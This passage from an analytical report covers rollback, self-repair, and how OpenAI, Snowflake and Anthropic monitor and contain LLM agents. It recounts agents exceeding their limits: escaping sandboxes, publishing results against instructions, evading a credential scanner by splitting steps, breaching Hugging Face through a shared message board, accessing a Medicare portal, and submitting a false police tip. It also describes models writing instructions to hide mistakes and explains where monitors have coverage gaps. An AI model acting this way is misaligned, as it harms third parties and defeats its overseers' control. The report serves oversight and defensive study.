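Restoring a checkpoint can also cause harm. If the platform returns the agent to a point just before a payment it has already made, the agent may charge the customer a second time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent systems address this by recording which actions have already had effects outside the platform. One of them, Planarian, stores copies of local data and a compensating action for each remote change. Its rollback works only if those compensating actions exist and succeed.

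After a rollback, statements in the agent's own text, such as "the old tables are gone", may no longer be true. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) addresses this by restoring claims about the environment along with the checkpoint while keeping general lessons. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores the agent's context and environment together, and adds a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

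*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined, with rollback of external effects rarer still. The platform has to prepare for rollback when the agent acts, because it can't refund a payment if it never recorded which payment the agent made. POLAR's software works out a recovery sequence beforehand and shows it to the person approving the action. An approver could then learn that a deletion can't be undone before allowing it.

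### Repairing damage by a written procedure

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds incident response into the agent's loop. After a tool call, the agent checks for damage using rules written in plain language. One rule covers sensitive files copied into an unprotected folder. If the agent finds such a copy, it deletes the copy, confirms that no others remain, and ends the original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

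The results depended heavily on whether repair was possible at all:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Web browsing | 47 | 44 | 43 |
| Coding | 567 | 542 | 122 |

The coding agent repaired every incident in the seven categories that Xiao and colleagues considered repairable. The other 445 incidents, more than three quarters of the total, were in categories they classed as irreversible, such as publishing or deleting sensitive files. That classification may be too broad, since it includes buggy code that someone could presumably rewrite. Even so, a platform that relied on repair alone could not undo a file leak.

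Using a language model for the checks also makes them slow. The household agent took about nine seconds to identify an incident and another 22 to repair it. Safe tasks took 40–44% longer with the checks than without. None of 85 safe tasks set off a false alarm, but a sample this small is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3.5%. The agent also failed 27 of the 35 safe browsing tasks for unrelated reasons, so it may not have reached the steps most likely to cause a false alarm.

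The new blocking rules reduced repeat incidents. When the coding agent worked through the same 100 risky tasks three times, incidents fell from 54 to six and then to none. Because the tasks were the same each time, this was an easier test than preventing new kinds of mistake. Xiao and colleagues also didn't measure whether the accumulated rules blocked legitimate work. A rule written after one incident stays in force, so it could block legitimate work in any later task.

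### Returning to an earlier step

Dubey also tested repair, on runs with wrong answers that the fixed checks of totals and required calls had caught. The software returned each run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let it continue with different kinds of help:

| What the agent received | Wrong runs corrected |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
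| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The check's findings, including the figures | 36% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |

Each percentage is an average over three attempts at the same 55 runs. After Dubey allowed for the number of comparisons, only naming the failed check was clearly better than a plain retry. It raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. It broke no correct runs, because the checks hadn't flagged any.

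These tasks involved looking up facts and calculating, so restoring the conversation was enough. An agent that had deleted a table would also need the table's data restored. In a smaller test with five kinds of injected fault, a retry fixed only agents that had drifted from their goal, and it worked in four of the five such cases. If a tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again, but the intervention still helped somewhat by ending loops after ten steps instead of 30.

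### Can an agent repair its own mistake?

Most of the experimental evidence supports Vanlightly's warning from the Gemini CLI incident that a mistaken agent is a poor choice to repair its own damage.

In Zhao and colleagues' test, agents that critiqued their own failed runs repaired 55 of the 123 tasks, only two more than agents that tried again without a critique. On the bank tasks, the critique made no difference. In one of them, the agent had to deposit a $25 cheque and then close the customer's account. It left out the amount, so the deposit failed and the account stayed open. When it tried to repair the run, it blamed the account information and made the same incomplete call again.

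Xiao and colleagues compared written repair procedures with repairs the agent devised itself. The household agent succeeded 92% of the time with a procedure and 81% without one. For the browsing agent, the figures were 98% and 77%, but the 98% appears to leave out three incidents the agent never detected, since the percentages match 43 of 44 incidents and 36 of 47. Counting those three as failures lowers 98% to 91%, still well above 77%. Without a procedure, both agents also took about 30% longer to respond.

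Dubey's results suggest that a model can often correct its own error once something outside the model reveals it. Naming the failed check worked at least as well as supplying figures, even though nearly half of the messages with figures contained the correct total. Having a reason to doubt its answer seems to have helped the agent more than seeing the correct one. A general instruction to check its work may also have helped, but that result is weaker.

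None of these experiments isolates the effect of a shared misunderstanding. In AgentTether, a different model made the diagnosis, but it also had more evidence than the agent did. A better test would give the same evidence to the original agent and to a copy that had not seen the failed run. If the copy repaired more damage, the original agent's history would be the likely obstacle.

Until someone runs such a test, the safer design is to give the agent evidence from another source. If the shop's agent assumes that "test" means disposable, it will probably repeat that assumption when asked whether the deletion was safe. Telling it that customers wrote to the table a minute ago gives it evidence that the assumption is wrong. The platform can then restore the table from its own record of what the agent deleted.

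## What monitors in daily use flag and miss

A company that monitors real work usually learns that its monitor missed something only if somebody finds it some other way, whereas an experimenter who plants an error can check whether the monitor caught it. OpenAI and the data company Snowflake have published accounts of how they monitor agents inside their own organisations, and two outside researchers have examined OpenAI's system.

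### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes a language model that monitored the company's internal coding agents for misalignment, meaning actions against the intentions of the people they work for. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

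At the shop, half an hour would be far too late to save `checkout_test` or its snapshots. A monitor like this is better suited to agents that work for hours, and to finding recurring behavior that a company can correct in the model or the software around it.

OpenAI found its models disguising commands, working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. It found no sabotage and no sign of goals beyond the task. The models were mostly too eager to finish the user's task, which is the overreach described at the start of this report.

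Some cases were hard to interpret even with the agent's reasoning available. In one run, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with instructions to delete the sender's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, but the agent could also have been trying to make the questions stop. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes monitoring a model's written reasoning as effective for detecting misbehaviour, but says it may be fragile as training methods change and models grow.

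OpenAI said that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. This unmonitored traffic could matter more than its size suggests, because improvised set-ups may also lack other safeguards.

### Judging a whole session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which the company first tried in limited internal use. The model often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it ran), whereas earlier models usually gave up.

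In one test, the agent worked on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The competition's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the agent followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results. Staff soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later records, including one from another company's agent, built on its method.

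In another case, the agent tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that scored the task. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a credential. The agent then achieved the same goal through steps the scanner didn't recognise, and wrote that it was doing so to avoid the scanner. These steps got through because the scanner checked each action separately and nothing connected them to the blocked attempt.

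OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it grows for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions. If the alarm was false, the user can let the agent continue.

Since a pause does little harm, this design can tolerate many false alarms. It also leaves the decision to the user, who knows best what they asked for. But the user wants the task finished, and may not be able to judge whether, say, a login to a colleague's machine is a security problem. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. OpenAI doesn't give a false alarm rate for either version, so readers can't tell how much legitimate work the monitor held up.

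OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. In one miss, the agent logged in to its user's other machines without a good reason and tried to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on a shared computing system, but the command timed out before it took effect.

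The second example makes the severity rating seem too lenient. An agent at Snowflake did something similar, ending a process for all users of a cloud workspace, and Snowflake counted it as confirmed rogue activity. A company that grades severity by outcome will record a near miss as minor, even though the same command could do serious damage next time.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the following weeks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding depends largely on whether the same monitor would have detected any circumvention.

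In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi objects to patching one observed problem after another, which he compares to sitting on a time bomb. A version of this objection could apply to the replay test, since a monitor built in response to certain failures should do well on them.

### Staged monitoring and its cost

Having a powerful model reread every trajectory is expensive, so companies tend to check in stages. A cheap first pass examines every trajectory and selects some for closer review.

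Suppose an agent's run costs $1, a quick check 1 cent and a thorough check 50 cents. Checking every run thoroughly would add 50% to the bill. If the quick check passes on only a tenth of the runs, the average cost per run is

$0.01 + 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.06

The saving comes with more missed cases, because a run is caught only if both stages flag it. If the first stage catches 95% of inappropriate runs and the second recognises 90% of those it receives, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. Improving the second stage cannot raise this above 95%, because the first stage has already discarded the other 5%. The first stage should therefore be the more sensitive one, even if it raises many false alarms.

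OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced a staged system of this kind. Classifiers inspect the agent's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the system covers all reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, it covers every use that involves tools.

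OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the activity has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when uncertain is sensible if the possible loss is large, but the agent may keep working during the two periods, which total an hour.

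The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, although OpenAI says this varies a lot. At that rate, monitoring would cost about $200,000 for every $1 million spent on the agents' computing. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. OpenAI's figure is well below that, but it is still a large sum for a company with many agents and small losses to prevent.

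By late October the system had four layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers from zero:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Flag possible problems in the model's internal activity, at the cost of some false alarms |
| 1: reviewer model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2: investigating agent | Reconstructs what happened from the agent's full history, and can run code to examine the evidence |
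| 3: automated investigation | For sensitive work, compares the trajectory with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person |

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most advanced training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. A turn can last for hours, so a check could come long after the action. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

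The system can be faster than that. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But one case that a company chose to describe is weak evidence of the usual delay.

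The delay also depends on whether anybody receives the alert. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, outside the most advanced training, alerts reach human responders only during working hours, and that OpenAI has switched them off for internal coding traffic. The October system therefore seems to offer less alerting than the March one, although staff may still review the findings later. These gaps strengthen the case for an automatic pause at night.

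### What 610 flagged sessions turned out to be

In October 2026 Snowflake published the counts needed to calculate its detector's precision. Reviewers examined the original requests, the agents' actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcomes for 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in a fixed sample of internal data.

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
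| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Confirmed precision is 21/610, or 3.4%, so a reviewer had to read about 29 sessions to find each confirmed case. If every candidate and unresolved session were a true detection, precision would rise to 49/610, or 8.0%. The detector's usefulness doesn't depend much on how those sessions are resolved.

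Not all of the 21 confirmed cases were inappropriate actions by agents. They included agents that exceeded their instructions, but also people misusing agents for cyberattacks, which is what the detector mainly looks for. Some cases were attempts that another control had already blocked.

Most of the false alarms came from work that involves the same steps as an attack. Snowflake lists defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of system records and code optimisation. An engineer testing whether outsiders could reach a customer database has to try to reach it. Someone checking permissions looks up what each account can open, as an intruder would after stealing a password. The commands may be identical, so distinguishing legitimate work from an attack depends on who asked for it and whether they had permission to ask. That evidence is often in a work order or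 staff directory that the detector never received.

For this reason, Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the detector's confidence could replace context. It now plans to treat ownership, authorisation, the scope of the request and the action's effect as the primary evidence when deciding whether to escalate a case.

An automatic response could still be worthwhile despite the low precision. With a precision of 3.4% and a cost of $200 for each needless stop, stopping an agent saves money if acting early would prevent an average loss of more than about $5,600 per confirmed case. If a pause costs $10, that threshold falls to about $280. But the blocked attempts would have caused no loss, which lowers the average. Security staff would also face most of the needless stops and might reasonably ask for an exemption, but their agents often have the widest access.

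Snowflake warns against treating these results as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector chose the sessions, so they don't show what it missed, and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The same announcement mentions an accuracy of 98.2% with faster models, but that figure isn't comparable to the 3.4% because it measures something else. For comparison, a program that called all 582 flagged sessions with a clear verdict harmless would have been right 96% of the time.

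### How context changes the results

In Snowflake's two-stage design, a lightweight model screens each trajectory and discards those it classifies as harmless. A stronger model then examines the rest with additional context, such as the user's role and what they are authorised to do. Each stage returns a decision, supporting evidence, a short explanation and a confidence score. Before either stage, software removes access keys and users' identities from the text. The platform stores the identities separately, so authorised staff can still find out whose agent it was.

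Snowflake tested the design on about 6,000 sessions by staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. The detector initially found risky activity by every tester, but it issued no alerts once it took the authorised scope of their tests into account.

This is much more convenient, and possibly more precise. But if an agent has permission to attack ten machines and the record of that permission is vague, the monitor may now also pass an attack on an eleventh. The test could reveal this error only if it included sessions in which an agent was known to have exceeded its permission, and Snowflake doesn't report any.

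A second trial ran the detector on about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff, and it flagged three people. One case was the agent that ended a process for everyone in a workspace. The other two were false alarms, involving developers whose work looked like mapping a network. One true case out of three is far better than 21 out of 610, but three people are too few to establish a rate, and the earlier review counted sessions rather than people.

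Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take up to six hours, so one person could just about do it. If precision were still 3.4%, that person would find roughly one real case a day. Precision may well be higher with the better context, but Snowflake hasn't published a figure for daily use.

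### How much a monitor receives

A monitor can't flag an action that never reaches it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI, mainly to examine what fraction of agent activity the company monitored and whether an agent could in principle disable the monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their three weeks of work, from 21 July to 11 August. They had access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

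CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models that matched or exceeded GPT-5.5. Eligible traffic is traffic the system was supposed to check, whether or not it did. Diario TI reports a separate finding that around 10% of the coding traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

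The estimate and the 99.9% that OpenAI published in March could both be correct, because the March figure covered coding agents in the spring, while the estimate covers all internal agents on the newer models in July. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought riskiest and had not monitored every run with tools. Anyone relying on the 99.9% figure alone would have greatly overestimated how much the company was checking by July.

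Coverage limits everything else a monitor can achieve. If e is the share of traffic eligible for monitoring, r the share of that traffic the monitor actually reviews, and d the share of inappropriate actions it recognises when it does, then the share it catches overall is

e × r × d

Suppose d is 90% and the 10% gap in coding traffic applies to all eligible traffic, so r is also 90%. With e between 75% and 94%, the monitor would catch between 61% and 76% of inappropriate actions. The formula assumes that such actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. They could be rarer in unmonitored traffic if OpenAI was right about which uses were riskiest.

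Two researchers with access to the code and the engineers could not narrow the estimate to a range of less than 19 percentage points. A company without a complete list of its agents has no reliable total from which to calculate a percentage.

The researchers also found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from being monitored. This is not evidence that any agent exploited them. OpenAI told METR that it has since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked. The exercise did not cover changes OpenAI was making at the time. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes METR's caution that it did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage". The 75–94% figure therefore describes the system up to 21 July 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026)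 reports OpenAI's claim that the newer system covers all internal coding traffic and every training run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra.

Anthropic has gaps of its own. It reviews transcripts of internal use after the event and, according to Diario TI, checks some of the traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it. The traffic sampled at this rate included the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models entered real systems without authorisation. At 0.2%, a single transcript has a one in 500 chance of being reviewed. Even if an incident produced 100 transcripts, the chance that the sample would include at least one is only

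1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Sampling at this rate can estimate how common a frequent behaviour is, but it is nearly useless for noticing a rare incident in time to respond. An earlier METR test also found that a programming error had left calls to Anthropic's subagents (agents that another agent starts) unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the error within 24 hours, but it would presumably have persisted if nobody had looked.

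### Looking for missed cases

Each way of looking for what a monitor missed finds only some of it. One way is to compare the monitor's flags with problems that people reported independently. OpenAI's March monitor flagged everything that employees had reported, along with cases that nobody had reported. But if employees had reported 30 problems, for example, a monitor that caught them all could still be missing up to a tenth of similar ones (at 95% confidence). Employees are also unlikely to report actions they never noticed, which are the ones a monitor is most needed for.

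Monitors can also be tested on records of past incidents. OpenAI reported that its October system, run on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has validated this result. OpenAI also knew what it wanted the monitor to find when it ran the test.

A random sample of unflagged activity can reveal cases that nobody suspected. OpenAI sends its reviewer model a random 5% of the activity its probes don't flag, partly because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Suppose the probes don't flag 200,000 runs, and later layers confirm three of the 10,000 sampled runs as inappropriate. The estimated number missed is 3 / 0.05, or 60, but because three is a small count, the true number could plausibly be from 12 to 175.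 Even if the sample contained no inappropriate runs, the probes could have missed about 60.

This estimate includes only cases that the later layers can recognise. If the reviewer model treats a certain kind of overreach as normal, neither the flags nor the sample will reveal it. Snowflake tried to reduce this problem in its trials by having three reasoning models review every trace, including those the detector had marked harmless, and sending their disagreements to people. A mistake that all three models make would still not reach people. Snowflake doesn't say how many missed cases the exercise found.

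Companies discover some misses only when they look again later. In September, OpenAI published reports on six kinds of unexpected behaviour. In one case, an agent searching for revenue figures used access keys exposed in public code and ended up inventing the figures. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this ten days after it happened. OpenAI took 22 days to discover another case, in which a model had written stray instructions into the summaries it uses to continue its own work, including one to ignore the developer's messages. A 30-minute target for alerts can't apply to behaviour that the monitor doesn't yet classify as a problem.

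### Companies reporting on themselves

Most of these figures come from the companies that built the monitors. Snowflake is preparing to sell its detector, and OpenAI has reasons to show that its models are under control, but both have published unfavorable results, such as 561 needless flags and incidents that took weeks to discover. Many of the figures also can't be turned into rates, which is a larger problem.

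Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got past monitors or other safeguards. Most of the results are not public, and the sources knew of no tangible harm. Without the number of runs, the count doesn't show how common such behaviour is. That many incidents in a hundred thousand runs would mean something is badly wrong with the models, but in ten billion runs they would be very rare. The count would also rise if a company improved its monitoring, even if its agents behaved as before.

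OpenAI did publish one pair of rates, both from training. Its monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they examined for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates are more useful than counts because they show how common the behaviour was among monitored summaries. The drop suggests that the behaviour became less common, but it could also reflect different tasks or a monitor that recognises the behaviour less well in the newer model. Neither figure gives the rate in ordinary use. Mediafax notes OpenAI's warning that the individual incidents don't measure how often its models behave this way.

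Outside assessment can help, but how much depends on what the assessors are allowed to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the METR and Redwood researchers, but the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and that the researchers could not independently disclose what was removed.

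In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are somewhat better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Among other claims, Apollo will test whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert oversight would be detectable. OpenAI's own counts of flags can't settle this because they don't include missed cases.

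## What incident reports show about delay and containment

Incident reports can show how quickly people act on a monitor's alerts, which its detection rate doesn't measure. The reports give times for the agent's action, the first sign that somebody noticed, the stop, and the message to the people affected. Four cases from 2026 show delays of days to months. In the two with detailed timelines, most of the delay came before anybody had decided to stop the agent.

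### Two weeks of warning at OpenAI

The fullest timeline is in OpenAI's own technical report (August 2026) on the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents' sandboxes from the internet, but all the agents fetched software packages from a shared internal server, and some began leaving each other messages there.

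| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Exchanged messages on the server and reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and probed other machines | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
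| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | After another alert, responders found the takeover, shut the server down and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted its security tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's internal systems | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 |
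| 20 July | | OpenAI began containment, linked the two cases and told Hugging Face |

The alert of 27 June was correct, and it came two weeks before the breach. Responders worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. If OpenAI had paused the test, it would have lost some time and a few test results, so the evidence was already more than enough to justify a pause under the formula for acting first. The staff who let the test continue may have expected a hacking test to produce suspicious activity. Most of the false alarms from Snowflake's detector had a similar cause, but here the suspicious activity was out of bounds.

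What the responders learned also didn't reach everyone who needed it. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered, although responders had found it a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

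The restart on 7 July came a day after OpenAI rebuilt the server. The rebuild closed the weakness the agents had used in June, but they found a different one and reached the internet about 47 hours after the new server came online.

### Who noticed, and what they could have noticed earlier

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in by an autonomous agent. It contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

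Three days later, OpenAI's responders made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the name of OpenAI's server.

Agents continued their intrusion for hours after the alert that started OpenAI's response. They stole more credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets. Then, at 16:48 on 19 July, nearly five hours after the alert, an agent created a new administrator account. Responders removed the agents' footholds in the first hours of 20 July.

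In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work for METR at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents had a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it.

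OpenAI's timeline contains signals from single agents, although Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually and that the danger emerged only at the level of the group. On 9 July, for instance, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. A monitor that followed up blocked attempts would have had good reason to check what the agent did next. Arora is right, however, that a monitor reading one trajectory at a time would miss the coordination between agents.

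The test itself contained an even earlier clue. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A platform could therefore watch long, unsuccessful runs more closely, or end them sooner, before it has any evidence of wrongdoing.

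OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it didn't apply other checks it had. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Business Today reports that in a replay of the incident, OpenAI's newer monitoring system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach.

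Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop a test, but an earlier alert helps only if somebody is obliged to act on it. OpenAI had two weeks after the June alert and didn't use them. Its newer rule requires staff to pause the activity unless they can quickly rule out a real problem, which addresses the failure to act more directly than better detection does. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond.

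### The Medicare portal and the outside test of Gemini

In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to summarise publicly available data on medical spending. According to Arora, the agent tried another route after being denied access through the first, and a monitor should have treated that sequence as a warning sign.

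A simple rule could detect this by flagging any agent that is refused a resource and then requests it by another route. It would also flag a lot of harmless behaviour. An agent that can't open a report on one website will often look for a copy on another, as a helpful researcher would. The rule would be more precise if it also took into account who owns the resource and whether the second route was open to the public. Even without that information, a short pause would cause little disruption.

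TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, puts the delay between the access and OpenAI's notice to Australia at 84 days. That includes both the time OpenAI took to find out and the time it then took to tell anyone, and better monitoring would shorten only the time it took to find out.

In May, Google's Gemini model breached three companies during a test by an outside firm. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm the breaches. Google may have suspected them earlier.

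Tests run by outside firms carry a particular risk of delay because the laboratory and the firm may each expect the other to be watching. Misunderstandings between them can also cause the incident. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet.

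OpenAI's search for further cases shows how expensive late detection can be. The Indian Express reports that the company is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of data, and has told over 100 organisations about potential unauthorised activity by its agents. That money could have paid for a good deal of monitoring while the agents were running.

### A false tip to the police

The fourth case, at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, involved a false tip rather than a break-in. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions forbade logging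 in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The agent submits the tip, and the police system classifies it as spam |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the submission |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 8 October | Company and police representatives meet |

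It took 72 days to detect the incident and another nine to tell the police. The signal was an ordinary form submission, which would not have stood out among login failures or network scans. A security monitor designed to detect intrusions had nothing to flag, and the police found no evidence of unauthorised access to their systems. The test didn't need real submissions to succeed, so a simple inline check could have held every submission to an outside website until a person had seen it.

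A spam filter prevented damage from a false homicide tip that an Anthropic AI model submitted to a police department. No investigator received the tip, and nobody at the department knew what the filter had caught. After discovering the tip, Anthropic ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

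Anthropic said that this and the other incidents it had identified had minimal real-world impact, whereas the police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Both positions are reasonable, because a delay can be unacceptable for the harm it could have caused, even if its actual impact was minimal. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those 72 days following a lead that Anthropic could have withdrawn.

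A legal reporting deadline might not have made much difference. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If such a deadline ran from discovery and covered this kind of case, the police would have heard after 75 days instead of 81.

### What each way of stopping an agent leaves running

"Stopping the agent" can mean several different things, and none of them is complete by itself.

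| Measure | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End its processes | The agent's software and programs on that machine | Accounts it created, copies on other machines, and other agents that have read its messages |
| Cut off model output | New decisions and tool calls | Scripts it has started and commands it has already sent |
| Revoke credentials | New requests that use those credentials | Running programs, and access through credentials nobody knows it has |
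| Close network access | Traffic in and out of its environment | Activity inside the environment, and anything it has placed outside |

Suppose the shop's agent has written a script that deletes old orders one at a time, and has started it on another server. Cutting off the model's output won't stop the script, and ending the agent's processes may not either, because the script runs elsewhere. Revoking the database password stops the deletions, as long as the database also closes connections that are already open. The platform still has to find the script, or the deletions will resume when staff issue a new password.

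OpenAI needed all of these measures in July. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere, cut off outbound network access for the affected kind of workload, and removed the package server from those workloads.

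Revoking credentials once was also insufficient because of what the agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key left over from the earlier activity. The key let them issue themselves new administrator credentials at any time, so cancelling the old ones would not have kept them out. In such a case, the platform has to replace the key and rebuild the systems where copies could be hidden.

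The agents' activity also extended to systems OpenAI didn't control. Agents had stored data in an account at another organisation and used a program at a hosting company as a relay. Closing OpenAI's network would have cut the agents off from both, but the data and the program would have stayed in place. The stolen Hugging Face credentials worked until Hugging Face replaced them, which only Hugging Face could do.

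It can also be hard to find everything that needs to be stopped. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the family of models responsible for most of the attack. Six days later it found another version in use and shut that down too. To be sure that an order to stop a model has reached every copy, a company needs an up-to-date list of where each model is running.

### Control Room

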